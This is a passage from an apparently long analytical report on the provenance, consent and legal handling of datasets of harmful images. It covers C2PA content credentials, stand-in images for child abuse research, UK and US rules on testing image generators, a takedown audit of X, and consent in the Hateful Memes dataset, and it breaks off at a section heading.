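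The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, reconstructs missing records for existing datasets. In 2023 it traced the sources, creators and licences of more than 1,800 text datasets and found that popular hosting sites gave no licence for about 70% of them. A missing licence can be recovered only if it exists somewhere, and pictures of wounds scraped from a forum usually have none. The audit also did not cover photographs of people.

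The Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, wrote its *Data Provenance Standards* (2023) for companies deciding whether to use a dataset. The standards proposed eight areas: source, legal rights, privacy, date, data type, method of generation, intended use, and lineage (the earlier data the dataset came from). Each dataset also gets a unique identifier. According to CMS Critic, version 1.0.0 refined how companies record the consent wording they showed to people whose data they collected. A scraped photograph has no such wording, so an accurate record would leave that entry empty. The standards body OASIS took over the work in 2025 and put a draft dated May 2026 out for public review.

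Croissant is a standard, machine-readable format for describing a dataset's attributes, files, structure and meaning, so that search engines can find the dataset and programs can load it (*A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI*, 2024). NeurIPS now requires a Croissant file with every submission to its dataset tracks, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026). Making one usually starts with uploading the data to a public platform, which can't be done with a locked collection of harmful images. *Croissant Baker* offers a tool that runs on the owner's computer instead. Its output agreed 97–100% with reference descriptions in several fields, but a program that reads a folder can't discover who took a photograph or whether the person in it consented. Someone has to record that information in a table with one row per image, and Croissant can then describe the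 table's columns.

### How C2PA attaches a history to a file

C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, is an industry group whose standard covers individual files. Its steering committee includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard attaches a signed record called a manifest, whose parts C2PA (2025) explains. If the photographer at the march had used a camera that supports it, the process would have gone roughly like this:

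1. The camera writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as the device and the action "created". One assertion must be a hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the image data.
2. The camera lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key. A certificate shows whose key it is.
3. The camera stores the manifest inside the image file.
4. The newspaper's software recomputes the hash, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones. If someone has repainted the wound, the hash no longer matches.

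An editing program that supports C2PA adds a new manifest that records the earlier version as its "parent", so the history grows with each edit. Most websites don't add one. When a forum resizes the photograph, it writes a new file with different bytes. It may drop the manifest or keep one whose hash no longer matches the file, so the history is lost or invalid even though the picture looks the same. Even LinkedIn, which shows users a symbol on images with valid credentials, strips the credentials from the copy it displays, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry.

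IPTC also measures how often photo records survive on news sites. Its *C2PA content credentials* reports that 15 of the 6,845 images examined in July 2026 had a C2PA manifest. Thirteen manifests were valid, one image had changed after signing, and one certificate had expired. None of the certificates came from a camera maker, and OpenAI had issued the most, six. By November the proportion of images with a manifest had risen to 0.54%, according to IPTC's *Metawatch*, but the crawler found no embedded IPTC photo data for 377 of the 477 publishers. IPTC's *Per-field breakdown* reports that 7.1% of the July images included the creator's name and 0.7% included usage terms. A researcher who downloads a photograph from a newspaper's site will therefore usually have to copy the credit from the page by hand.

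A lost manifest can sometimes be recovered through a soft binding, which is an invisible watermark or a fingerprint that leads to a copy of the manifest in an online store. This helps the photographer but creates a privacy risk. A team might cover the protester's face and delete all the metadata, yet leave a watermark that leads back to the photographer's name and the time of the march.

A valid manifest shows that nobody has altered the signed statements, but the signer may have lied, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues found more basic faults. They replaced timestamps without detection and changed the location in a photograph from a Google Pixel 10 Pro, and a checking tool displayed the false location. IPTC says that recent versions have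 fixed the problems found in early ones, but Golaszewski and colleagues report that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. They also describe an image from Arizona's election office that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, though the file hadn't changed. A dataset team should therefore save the validation result on the day it downloads an image.

C2PA was designed to show who made and published a picture, but a complete history can endanger the person in it. IPTC advises news publishers to strip all existing C2PA data before publication and add a new manifest with only what they are willing to attest to. If a picture's location is missing, a newspaper may have removed it to protect the person shown, such as a protester, so researchers shouldn't try to restore it.

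### The NeurIPS checklist

NeurIPS authors answer a checklist, and the guidelines for three of its items are relevant to harmful images. Under "Safeguards", authors should describe how they avoided releasing unsafe images, because scraped datasets could pose safety risks. Under licences, they should provide the copyright and terms of service of each scraped source. Under new assets, they should discuss "whether and how consent was obtained from people whose asset is used".

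These items suit a general dataset better than a safety dataset. The makers of a violence benchmark intend to supply unsafe images, so asking them who can get the images and on what conditions would be more useful. The consent item also has a gap. The checklist uses "assets" for things like code, data and models, so "people whose asset is used" most naturally means the assets' owners. A team could answer the item in full by discussing photographers, without mentioning the protester.

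Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) give a recent set of answers in *MM-SCALE*, a benchmark that tests moral judgements about 8,444 generated pictures, some of them harmful or sensitive. They answered "Yes" on safeguards and cited content warnings, an opt-out for annotators and an audit of the images. But they describe the audit as a check for quality and artefacts, such as warped anatomy, and their answer doesn't explain how they avoided releasing unsafe pictures. They also answered "Yes" on licences, and named the two datasets they had used but not the licences, which they say are on the download page. They didn't discuss consent, which is understandable when the people in the pictures don't exist. However, 4,331 of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on part of LAION-5B, and none of the three items covers whose photographs a generator was trained on.

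### A record for one news photograph

Suppose a German university team finds the forum copy of the protester's photograph, traces it to the newspaper and adds it to a violence benchmark. The table shows what the photograph's record might contain.

| Field | Restricted entry | Public entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source and date | Addresses of the forum post, image file and newspaper page; downloaded 3 March 2026 | News photograph, found on a forum in 2026 |
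| Creator | Photographer and newspaper; separately, the forum user who reposted it | Photographer's name, if it doesn't lead to the protester |
| Terms | Newspaper sells licences; forum forbids scraping; saved copies of both sets of terms | All rights reserved |
| Basis for use | Copyright: research exception. Data protection: national research law. Ethics approval: number and date. Protester's consent: not sought | The same |
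| Identifiability | Face recognisable in original; caption gives city and date | Face covered |
| Abuse-image check | Hash lists used, their dates and the result | No match, March 2026 |
| Edits | Before collection: credit cropped out. By the team: resized, face covered, location tags deleted | The same |
| Access conditions | Approved users and dates of use | Models run on the team's server; no downloads |
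| Removal and expiry | Requests received and action taken | Contact address; review in 2028, deletion in 2031 unless renewed |

The basis for use needs separate entries for copyright and consent, because a copyright exception does not establish that the protester consented. "Not sought" is uncomfortable to write, but it is more honest than "N/A", which should mean that the picture shows nobody. Separate entries also help when the law changes. If Germany's Federal Court of Justice narrows the research exception in the Kneschke case, the team can find every picture that depends on that exception.

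The list of edits should include changes that other people made before the team found the image, such as removing a credit. Otherwise a later user may think the photograph never had one. If the team itself removed a visible watermark, the restricted record should include the watermark's wording and why and how the team removed it.

The record should give the result of the abuse-image check as "no match" rather than "clean", along with the date of the check, because hash lists of known abuse images are incomplete and keep growing. It should also include an expiry date, when the team must decide again whether it still needs the image. By 2031, for example, the models tested with a photo of a protester will be obsolete, but the protester may be living under a government that punishes people who marched.

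At ten minutes a picture, compiling these records for the 1,832 unsafe real images in UnsafeBench would take about 305 hours, or roughly eight weeks for one person. That is feasible for a benchmark but not for a training set of 700,000 pictures. The time required is a good reason to keep collections of real harmful images small.

### The exact source address

The web address an image came from is the most useful entry for holding a team to account, and also the most dangerous. An auditor can use it to compare the record with the original page, and a victim can use it to ask the host to delete the picture. But a stalker can also use it to find a caption with a name in it, and if the image is a stolen intimate photograph, the address may lead to a site with many more like it. A review of nude-image research linked only to well-known datasets for this reason.

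A team can publish the addresses, keep them in a restricted record, or publish only fingerprints of the images.

| | Public links | Restricted record | Fingerprints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can audit the sources | Anyone | Approved auditors | Nobody, without the originals |
| How a person finds their picture | Searches the list | Asks the team | Computes a fingerprint from their own copy |
| Main danger | Leads strangers to the picture and the person | Team loses the record or ignores requests | Anyone with a copy can learn that it is in the dataset |

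Image fingerprints could let a woman check whether her picture is in the dataset without sending it to anyone. Her phone would compute the fingerprint, and the dataset team would compare it with its own list. The fingerprint should be perceptual, so that it still matches if her copy is a different size. If the team publishes the whole list with labels, a former partner who has the picture can also learn that it is in the dataset, filed under "sexual". Keeping the list private and answering individual queries would be safer. Fingerprints still don't help someone filmed by a hidden camera, who may have no copy to compare.

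For harmful images, the best arrangement is probably a restricted record with the exact addresses, a private fingerprint check, and a public summary of how many images came from each kind of source. A second institution, such as a university library, should hold an encrypted copy of the record, because research groups break up and a removal contact is useless once the doctoral student who read the messages has left.

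### Releasing links or files

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) presents ICCWD, a dataset for testing software that detects children in pictures. Platforms use such software to enforce their rules on content involving minors. The dataset contains 10,000 ordinary web images with captions, including drawings and statues. Two of the researchers labelled every image and found 1,675 with a child. The researchers published a public link to each image, along with its caption, its label, the number of people in it and two digital fingerprints.

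Kireev and colleagues released only links so that people could take their pictures down from the original sites and prevent future downloads. They accepted that later users would test on slightly different sets, and considered the privacy benefit more important. This is reasonable for ordinary pictures, though a child in a photograph rarely controls the website or knows about the dataset. The release also gives strangers a labelled list of links to pictures of children. Kireev and colleagues consider the added risk marginal because larger public collections of child images already exist. That argument would be much weaker for pictures of injured children, because a short, accurately labelled list could be more harmful than a long, general one.

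#### How quickly links disappear

The addresses came from Conceptual Captions, a collection of 3.3 million web images that Google released in 2018. In September 2024 Kireev and colleagues could still download about 68% of them. If the loss was steady over six years, about 6% of the remaining links failed each year. At that rate, about 7,250 of ICCWD's 10,000 images would still be available after five years. More might remain available, since links that survived until 2024 may be on more stable sites.

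Lost images can change test scores if some kinds disappear faster than others. Amazon's age estimator identified 64.1% of the child images in ICCWD and found no face in 15.5%. If parents removed 30% of the pictures in which it can detect a face and none of the others, its score would fall to about 60%, although the software hadn't changed. Researchers can avoid this error by publishing the fingerprints of the images they downloaded, so that others can compare two models using only the images on which both were tested.

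#### When an address leads to something else

A website can replace an image, or its domain can expire and pass to a new owner, so ICCWD provides two hashes for checking downloaded images. If the SHA-256 hash matches, the file is identical. If it doesn't, the user can compare the perceptual hash, PDQ, and keep the image if the difference is small, because a different download method may have altered the file slightly. Kireev and colleagues don't specify how small the difference must be, so two teams could keep different images.

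The fingerprint check also happens after the download, so if a domain's new owner has put an illegal image at the old address, the user already has it when the check fails. Someone downloading sexual images from an old list of links should therefore have an outside service screen the links first, as Thiel did with LAION-5B.

| | Links | Files |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Host's deletion stops later downloads | Team must delete the picture and tell every user |
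| Link decay | Continuous | None |
| Reproducibility | Users test on different subsets | Everyone has the same version |
| Substituted content | Possible; fingerprints reveal it after download | The original host can't cause it |

Harmful images are better kept on a locked server, as in the proposed data trust. A stored copy remains after the host deletes the original, though, so the team should check the source addresses every few months. If a page has disappeared, the team should withhold the image until it knows whether someone removed it on purpose.

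### Passing a removal on to copies

Suppose the protester asks the team to remove the photograph after other researchers have received copies. A good procedure would have these steps:

1. The team suspends the picture while it considers the request, and asks for no more proof of identity than it needs.
2. It uses a perceptual fingerprint to find other versions in its collection, such as the uncropped newspaper original.
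3. It deletes the files, captions and addresses. It keeps one fingerprint so that it doesn't collect the picture again.
4. It sends the picture's identifier to every approved user, who must confirm deletion by a set date or lose access.
5. Anyone who has built a new dataset from the collection repeats these steps with their own users.
6. The team tells the protester which copies it could not reach, including the one on the forum, and whether any models were trained on the picture.

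The fifth step, passing on a removal, is the hardest with present documentation. The Data & Trust Alliance's lineage entry and C2PA's parent records both trace a new item back to its sources, but the team needs a list of everything that others have made from its data. It could require users to register each derived dataset as a condition of access, but it has no such list for a public download. A public notice of withdrawn items would need harmless ones mixed in, as in LAION's repair, so that it doesn't single out the harmful ones.

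The available evidence suggests that removals rarely reach all copies. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 papers for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). They found that researchers kept using MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, two collections of people's images, partly through derived datasets, after their makers withdrew them in 2019. Withdrawing LAION-5B and NudeNet didn't remove existing copies either.

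Those cases involved whole datasets and much publicity, so a request about a single picture is probably less effective. For example, ICCWD has its own list of addresses, so an entry that Google deleted from Conceptual Captions would remain in ICCWD. If the website deleted the picture instead, new users of either dataset could not download it, but Kireev and colleagues would still have any copy they kept from their 2024 download.

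Nobody seems to have measured how often an image removed from a dataset is also removed from the datasets derived from it. A dataset's maker could test this without risk to anyone by withdrawing 100 harmless pictures, notifying users in the normal way, and checking six months later how many derived datasets still contain them.

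## Studying child abuse imagery with stand-in images

Researchers can usually get real photographs of wounds, hate symbols or adult nudity, and the dispute is over whether they should. For child sexual abuse material, the law largely settles that question. Most countries make it a crime to possess such images, and British and American law generally treats generated ones as illegal too, so researchers can't get round the ban by having a model make new pictures. But developers still need to know whether their image generators will produce this material and whether their filters will catch it. Some researchers therefore use stand-in images, which are harmless generated or staged pictures that take the place of the harmful ones. A stand-in for abuse imagery must show something other than abuse, even if it is generated.

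### A child wearing glasses

In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested leaving pictures of children out of an image generator's training data, a safeguard that child protection groups recommend. They couldn't lawfully check whether a generator would still make abuse images, so they checked whether it would make a picture of a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because glasses raise no ethical concerns and, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether viewers take that person for a child. They found that the safeguard offers only limited protection by itself.

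Using stand-in images also spared the raters from having to look at abuse imagery. An ethics board approved the study, and the team recruited raters through Prolific, a site for paid research participants, at $12 an hour. The team told them that this was a general image annotation study, and at the end that some pictures might have been AI-generated. The paper's ethics appendix doesn't mention telling them that the pictures stood in for abuse images. Telling them at the start might have influenced their answers, but the team could have told them afterwards and let them withdraw their ratings. Some people, including survivors of abuse, might well want that choice.

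Creţu and colleagues labelled a set of web pictures by whether they showed children, but withheld it so that nobody could use it to test tools for collecting children's photographs. Six months earlier, several of the same researchers had published ICCWD, which contains labelled links to pictures of children. Both papers argue that offenders can already find large public collections of children's pictures. That argument would also have justified releasing the new labels, so the team seems to have become more cautious.

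#### The three child actors

For an experiment on pictures of a particular child, the team used photographs of three child actors aged eight to ten. They used as few children and photographs as they could, did not name the children, and published neither the photographs nor the models' pictures. They thought it unethical to have outsiders rate pictures of identifiable minors who hadn't agreed to it, so five internal raters did it instead. They promised to delete the models when the paper came out.

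The photographs came from the children's public social media profiles. Creţu and colleagues say that they followed the norms of their field and believed at the time that the posts showed the children consented to the photographs being public. They later wondered whether they should have bought posed stock photographs instead, since this would have given better evidence of consent and paid the photographer. Ideally, they write, researchers would ask a child and a parent for permission and collect the pictures directly from them, probably choosing a family that isn't famous.

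These doubts are justified. Most platforms don't allow eight-year-olds to have accounts, so an adult probably ran each profile, and the posts show at most that the adult wanted publicity for the child. Stock photographs have a similar weakness, because a parent who signs a release for an advertising picture doesn't have an experiment about abuse imagery in mind. Adults could instead contribute photographs of themselves as children. The pictures would look dated, and whoever took them may hold the copyright, but the people in them could consent for themselves.

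#### The children in the training data

The ethics appendix has much less on the other children whose pictures the study used. To compare generators trained with and without pictures of children, the team downloaded 34.3 million images from LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures that contain faces. They estimated from a labelled sample that 11.9% of the images, or about 4.1 million, showed children. The appendix doesn't discuss consent for these pictures.

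It doesn't mention screening the download for known abuse images either. LAION-Face is a subset of LAION-5B, where Thiel had found about one suspected abuse image in every 1.8 million. At that rate, 34.3 million images would include about 19. The true number could be much lower, because many links had probably stopped working before the download in autumn 2024, and the team may have screened the files without reporting it. Using stand-in images in the experiment doesn't keep illegal images out of the training data, so that data needs to be screened separately.

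### What a stand-in has to share with the real material

A stand-in doesn't have to look like abuse imagery. It has to share the features that decide whether the safeguard works. For a generator trained without pictures of children, at least three features matter:

- **Combination.** The generator has to put together a child and something it may have learned from pictures of adults. Glasses match this only partly. Children in glasses are common in ordinary photographs, so the generator may have seen the whole combination in pictures that the filter missed.
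- **Effect on the viewer.** Glasses cover part of the face and can make a person look older. Nudity can also change how old someone seems, but it draws attention to the body, and the study's pictures often didn't show one.
- **Judgement of success.** Paid raters decided whether a picture showed a child wearing glasses, but a real offender would decide whether a picture was of any use to them. The raters were stand-ins too, and they sometimes disagreed about whether a picture showed a child at all.

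Creţu and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. Their test covers clothed children with visible faces, and it can't show how a generator handles body poses or pictures without a face. They also can't confirm that glasses are a good substitute, because doing so would require an illegal experiment.

Another experiment required only a subject that the generator could not have seen in training, so the researchers used Sprigatito, a green cartoon cat from Pokémon that has little in common with a child. The character first appeared in November 2022, after the generator was trained. No person was involved, but the character's owners have rights in it, and the researchers relied on fair use.

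#### How a mismatch affects the result

A safeguard tested on stand-in images will look weaker than it is if the stand-in is easier for a generator to make than the real material, and stronger than it is if the stand-in is harder to make. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on both the test result and this difference in difficulty.

| | Safeguard stops the stand-in | Safeguard fails to stop it |
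|---|---|---|
| Stand-in is easier to make | Good evidence that the safeguard works | Weak evidence that it fails |
| Stand-in is harder to make | Weak evidence that the safeguard works | Good evidence that it fails |

A generator trained on little sexual material can probably make a picture of a child in glasses more easily than an abuse image, so the finding of limited protection is probably somewhat too pessimistic for that kind of generator. The difference may be small for a generator trained on a lot of pornography. In both cases, it is safer for developers not to rely on this safeguard alone, because overestimating its protection would do more harm than underestimating it.

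Thorn instead suggests treating a model as able to make sexual pictures of children if it can make both pictures of children and pictures of naked adults, according to *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025). A developer can check both abilities lawfully. The rule is cautious, because a model might have both abilities and still fail to combine them. For the same reason, the rule can't show whether a safeguard against combining them works.

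Suppose a company builds a detector for abuse images from two parts, one that recognises children and one that recognises nudity. It can test the first on ordinary pictures of children and the second on pictures of consenting adults. If each part catches 90% of what it should in these tests, and does as well on abuse images, the two together will catch between 80% and 90% of abuse images, depending on whether they miss the same ones. But if many abuse images are dark or show no face, the part that recognises children may do far worse on them, and the tests on lawful pictures wouldn't reveal it.

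#### What an authorised body could check

An organisation that may lawfully handle abuse images could test how good a stand-in is without showing the images to anyone outside. It could run ten safeguards on both the stand-in and the real material, and publish only how often the two results agreed. Ten agreements out of ten would be encouraging but not conclusive, since the true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 74%. The organisation would also have to repeat the comparison for new kinds of model.

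An easier step would be to publish statistics about the real images, such as the shares that show no face, a whole body or more than one person. Outside researchers could then choose stand-ins with the same mix. For pictures without faces, for example, they could test whether a detector recognises children in ordinary photographs that show only their hands or backs.

### Who may test for abuse images

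#### The British scheme

In the UK, testing whether an image generator can produce child abuse imagery has been legally risky, even for child protection organisations. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) explains that testers could commit an offence if they accidentally created criminal images. The foundation is one of the few bodies licensed to search for such material, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*.

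In November 2025 the government proposed a defence for "authorised persons" (Hansard, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, 2025). The minister responsible explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025) that the proposal also covered extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026).

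The relevant sections of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* have been in force since 29 June 2026, but they only allow a minister to create the defence through regulations, and ministers don't seem to have made any yet. A laboratory that began testing now, relying on the Act alone, could still commit an offence.

The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow ministers to suspend or withdraw it, charge fees to recover costs, and make a breach of the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025), names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The Act's wording would also allow a university to be authorised, though the fees might deter a small group. The section does not require developers to test.

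The defence could be useful beyond child abuse images. The Act's list of offences includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult, so an authorised team could test "nudifying" software without the legal risk such studies now carry. The team would still need consent from the people whose photographs it used.

The Act helps detection research much less. It defines testing as finding out whether a technology has been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or could be used to create it. A classifier doesn't create anything, so measuring how many real abuse images it misses seems to fall outside the definition. A team might be able to run its classifier on images produced in an authorised test of a generator, since the Act also covers activities "in connection with" such a test. But those images would be generated, and the classifier might do better or worse on photographs.

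This gap will soon matter more. In November 2026 the regulator Ofcom finalised rules that will require large platforms to use tools that detect previously unseen abuse images in publicly shared content. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the rules take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Hash matching can't find new images, so platforms will need classifiers, and somebody will have to measure how well those work on real material.

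#### The American position

American testers had no federal protection when Mithani wrote in September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but testers there could still face federal prosecution. Companies including Meta and Microsoft had still committed in 2024 to principles from Thorn that include testing their models for child abuse imagery. The law doesn't clearly allow this testing, which may be why few of the companies discuss it. Anthropic told Mithani that its in-house experts do such testing, but a company blog post about the work gave no details of the method.

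Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Mithani that the most effective remedy would be a narrow law protecting companies that test their models. The Department of Justice could also promise publicly not to prosecute, as it did for good-faith security researchers in 2022, or the president could issue an executive order. Either would be quicker, but a later administration could cancel it. Private agreements between the department and individual companies wouldn't scale.

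The main objection to legal protection is that offenders might pose as testers. To prevent this, Pfefferkorn proposes limiting protection to a company's employees and contractors. This would make the exemption harder to abuse, but it would leave out independent academics, who have less reason than a company to play down what they find. Requiring testers to be authorised in advance, as the UK plans to do, could protect academics too and still keep impostors out. Pfefferkorn has also encountered the political objection that protecting testers would help big technology companies, which some people in Congress would rather punish.

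Pfefferkorn asked Congress for such a law again after users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of real people, according to Newser. A Senate bill by John Cornyn and Andy Kim would protect companies that act in good faith and follow new guidelines on removing abuse images from their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. It would also fund research on automatic detection. The bill would help a laboratory in the position of NudeNet's users, but it isn't aimed at tests of what a finished model can produce.

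#### Working through hotlines and police

Researchers can already have someone else handle the images, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. Thorn's engineers work similarly. When one of their models doesn't perform as expected, they have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review the material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that this limits how fast they can work. Mithani describes the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children as the only group the US government has authorised to handle the material.

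A police force could test an outside team's classifier by running it on a database of known abuse images and returning only the scores. The team would never hold an image, and nobody new would see the children in the pictures. British police keep such a database, with millions of unique files, and border officers can use it in a similar way. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026), they can scan a traveller's device against it in about 15 seconds, and the software alerts them to a match without showing them the picture.

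The extra work would fall on organisations that are already busy. The Internet Watch Foundation confirmed 311,610 reports of abuse material in 2025, or more than 850 a day, according to the factsheet. Analysts who evaluate classifiers have less time for getting images removed. Companies that want their products evaluated should pay for extra staff, and the hotline should test on a fixed schedule rather than whenever a company asks.

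### Generated nudes in an audit of X

Stand-in images can also test how an institution behaves. Fontana and colleagues describe one such test, an audit of X published as *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media* (2024). In it, Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues uploaded 50 AI-generated nude images to X and reported 25 as non-consensual nudity and 25 as copyright infringement.

| Reason for the report | Images reported | Images removed | Time |
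|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | 25 | 25 | Within 25 hours |
| Non-consensual nudity | 25 | 0 | More than three weeks |

Chance can't plausibly explain such a large difference. If X handled each report separately, the true removal rate for the nudity reports was probably no higher than about 11%, even allowing for the small sample.

The stand-ins suited this question well. Both groups contained the same kind of picture, so they differed mainly in the reason given in the report. Using real intimate images would have exposed victims again, even though the answer didn't depend on who the victims were.

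The audit may exaggerate the difference a real victim would find between nudity and copyright reports. If X's reviewers noticed that the women didn't exist, they might have rejected the nudity reports because there was no victim. They would have had no such reason to reject the copyright reports, since a copyright complaint doesn't depend on whether the person pictured is real. X could check this by comparing its own removal times for real reports of each type, without sharing any pictures. The audit's result may also be out of date, because the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal deadline has applied since May 2026.

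The audit itself had drawbacks. Other users could have come across the pictures, and 25 reports about women who didn't exist went to the channel that real victims use. The result was so clear that a smaller sample would probably have been enough, though the researchers couldn't have known that beforehand.

### Victims behind generated images

A generated image can harm the person it shows. In *AI/ML Deepfake Research is Misaligned with AI-Generated Non-Consensual Intimate Imagery*, Qiwei, Santo and colleagues (2026) distinguish harm to viewers, whom a fake may deceive, from harm to the dignity of the person shown, which happens when someone uses a person's likeness in a way they didn't agree to. A fake nude of a real woman harms her even if every viewer knows it is fake, so labelling such pictures as fake, as forums that host them often do, doesn't protect her.

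On this view, whether an image is harmful depends on consent, not on whether it is real or generated. A real photograph can be harmless if the adult in it agreed to this use. But a researcher can't make a safe stand-in by digitally undressing a photograph of a stranger or putting a stranger's face on a generated body, because the stranger hasn't consented.

Qiwei and colleagues reviewed 39 highly cited papers and concluded that deepfake research neglects sexual images made without consent. Of these papers, 34 didn't mention such images, five mentioned them in passing, and none presented a defence designed specifically for them. The search may have contributed to this result, because it required words such as "detection", "forensics" or "watermark", which favour papers about telling real from fake. It might have missed a paper on protecting photographs from being altered to undress the people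 in them. The finding is better evidence about research on detecting fakes than about all research on image abuse.

#### Real children in generated images

Generated abuse images often show real children. According to the British factsheet, offenders adapt existing models using abuse images or pictures of a particular child, and the Internet Watch Foundation found a web page linking to models made to reproduce the likeness of 128 named abuse victims. Someone whose abuse ended years ago can therefore appear in new images of it. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reports that the hotline found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

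Even a picture that shows no identifiable child can make it harder to protect real children. The factsheet warns that the growing volume of generated material could affect efforts to identify real victims. If a research team managed to produce lawful but realistic imitations, it would still have to keep them secure, because a leaked copy could waste investigators' time on a search for a child who doesn't exist.

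#### The people in the generator's training data

For an audit like the one on X, a generated nude of an invented adult is probably a much safer stand-in. But the generator had to learn what bodies look like from existing images, and Qiwei and colleagues argue that training a model on nude images collected without consent crosses an ethical red line.

Their own definition of harm doesn't quite support this objection, because it depends on the use of someone's likeness, and a well-blended generated picture may not look like any of the thousands of people whose photographs the model learned from. The objection makes more sense if it is about how developers got and used the photographs. Those people had a right to refuse, and nobody asked them, whatever the output looks like. The objection is much stronger for children in abuse images, because the original pictures record a crime and their circulation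 continues the harm.

Making one more stand-in image with a model already trained on abuse images adds little to the wrong done by that training, and much less than copying a real victim's photograph into a dataset. The choice of model still matters, because research use can help keep such a model in circulation. A team should avoid models with known abuse images in their training data, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and prefer one whose developer documents where the training images came from. It should record the model and version with each stand-in image, so that it can find and replace those images if someone later discovers a problem with the training data.

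A generator can also reproduce a face from its training data, so an "invented" person may be real. Checking for this by uploading generated nudes to a commercial face-search engine would give the pictures to another company. It is safer to generate the face first, search for it on its own, and make the rest of the picture only if no close match appears.

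## Datasets made with paid participants and licensed images

Researchers who need pictures of real people can ask them first and pay them. The usual objection is that this is too slow and expensive to be practical, and that the pictures look staged. Three datasets whose makers sought permission help test that objection. Facebook's Hateful Memes and Deepfake Detection Challenge both date from 2020, and researchers now use newer tests. Sony's FHIBE, from 2025, contains nothing harmful but has by far the most thorough consent process of the three.

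### Hateful Memes

Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) built the dataset for *The Hateful Memes Challenge* to test whether models could recognise hate that arises only when a picture and a caption appear together. They didn't know who had made the memes they found online, so they had annotators rebuild them with stock photographs from Getty Images.

1. The team took more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and pictures that weren't memes left 162,000.
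2. Annotators discarded memes that weren't in English or that contained nudity, self-injury, calls to violence or slurs, among other things. About 46,000 remained.
3. For each meme, they searched Getty's collection for a photograph that would preserve its meaning. If they found none, they dropped the meme.
4. They placed the original text on the new photograph, and other annotators rated how hateful the result was.
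5. For each hateful meme, they tried to make a harmless counterpart by changing only the picture or only the text.

The finished dataset has 10,000 memes, including the counterparts. Annotators spent an average of 27 minutes on each meme, or about 4,500 hours in total. The counterparts made the test hard. People classified 84.7% of the memes correctly, while the best model at the time classified 69.5% correctly.

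Getty agreed to let Facebook redistribute the photographs for research. Under Facebook's *Hateful Memes Dataset License Agreement*, users may print up to 100 images in publications and must name the photographer if the name is listed. They can't pass the dataset on, and must delete it whenever Facebook asks. Photographers therefore got credit and presumably a fee, which few people whose work is in scraped datasets get. The agreement allows the dataset to be used only for detecting "manipulated media", although it was made for detecting hateful memes. Facebook may have copied the wording from its deepfake project.

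#### Did the models agree?

Kiela and colleagues don't discuss whether the people in the photographs agreed to appear beside hateful text. An object detector found people in the memes far more often than anything else. In the part of the dataset that the team analysed by type of hate, 47% of the attacks concerned race or ethnicity and 39% concerned religion. Someone who posed for an ordinary office scene could therefore have become the target of a joke about their apparent religion.

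Stock models normally sign a release, a form that permits others to use their picture. One agency's form, Glasshouse Images' *Model Release* (2023), allows any purpose "except pornographic or defamatory" and lets users add text. Signers also accept that others may associate them with an ethnicity that isn't theirs. Read literally, such a form would permit many hateful memes, but few people who sign a form about advertising and packaging would expect to appear in a hateful meme. Models have objected to much milder uses. Mondaq's *Can an "unrestricted" release be restricted?* describes how Elodie Passelaigue sued Getty over Botox advertisements, although she had given the photographer an "unrestricted right" to use her likeness.

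It is also doubtful that the models in the photographs agreed to their use in machine learning. Getty Images (2022) announced the industry's first model release covering AI almost two years after Hateful Memes appeared. Getty's current standard licence (Getty Images, 2026) forbids AI use without special authorisation and does not promise that models consented to it. For news and other "editorial" photographs, Getty generally has no releases at all. Facebook negotiated its own licence in 2020, possibly on different terms, but Getty could not give Facebook any consent that the models had not given.

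Facebook's agreement offers the models one protection. Anyone who shows them in connection with an "unflattering or unduly controversial" subject must state that they are models, for example with the words "Posed by model". This helps in a published paper, but the notice is lost when someone copies the picture without its caption.

Facebook thus had permission from the photographers but probably no meaningful permission from the people in the photos. It could have hired a few hundred models, shown them the kinds of attack involved, and let them refuse any they disliked. This would have added moderately to the cost of a project that already needed 4,500 hours of annotation.

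Using stock photographs also made the dataset less realistic. It excludes memes that depend on a particular cartoon or film still, as well as everything annotators discarded as too harmful. MemeSafetyBench, a more recent test, again uses memes from the web.

### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

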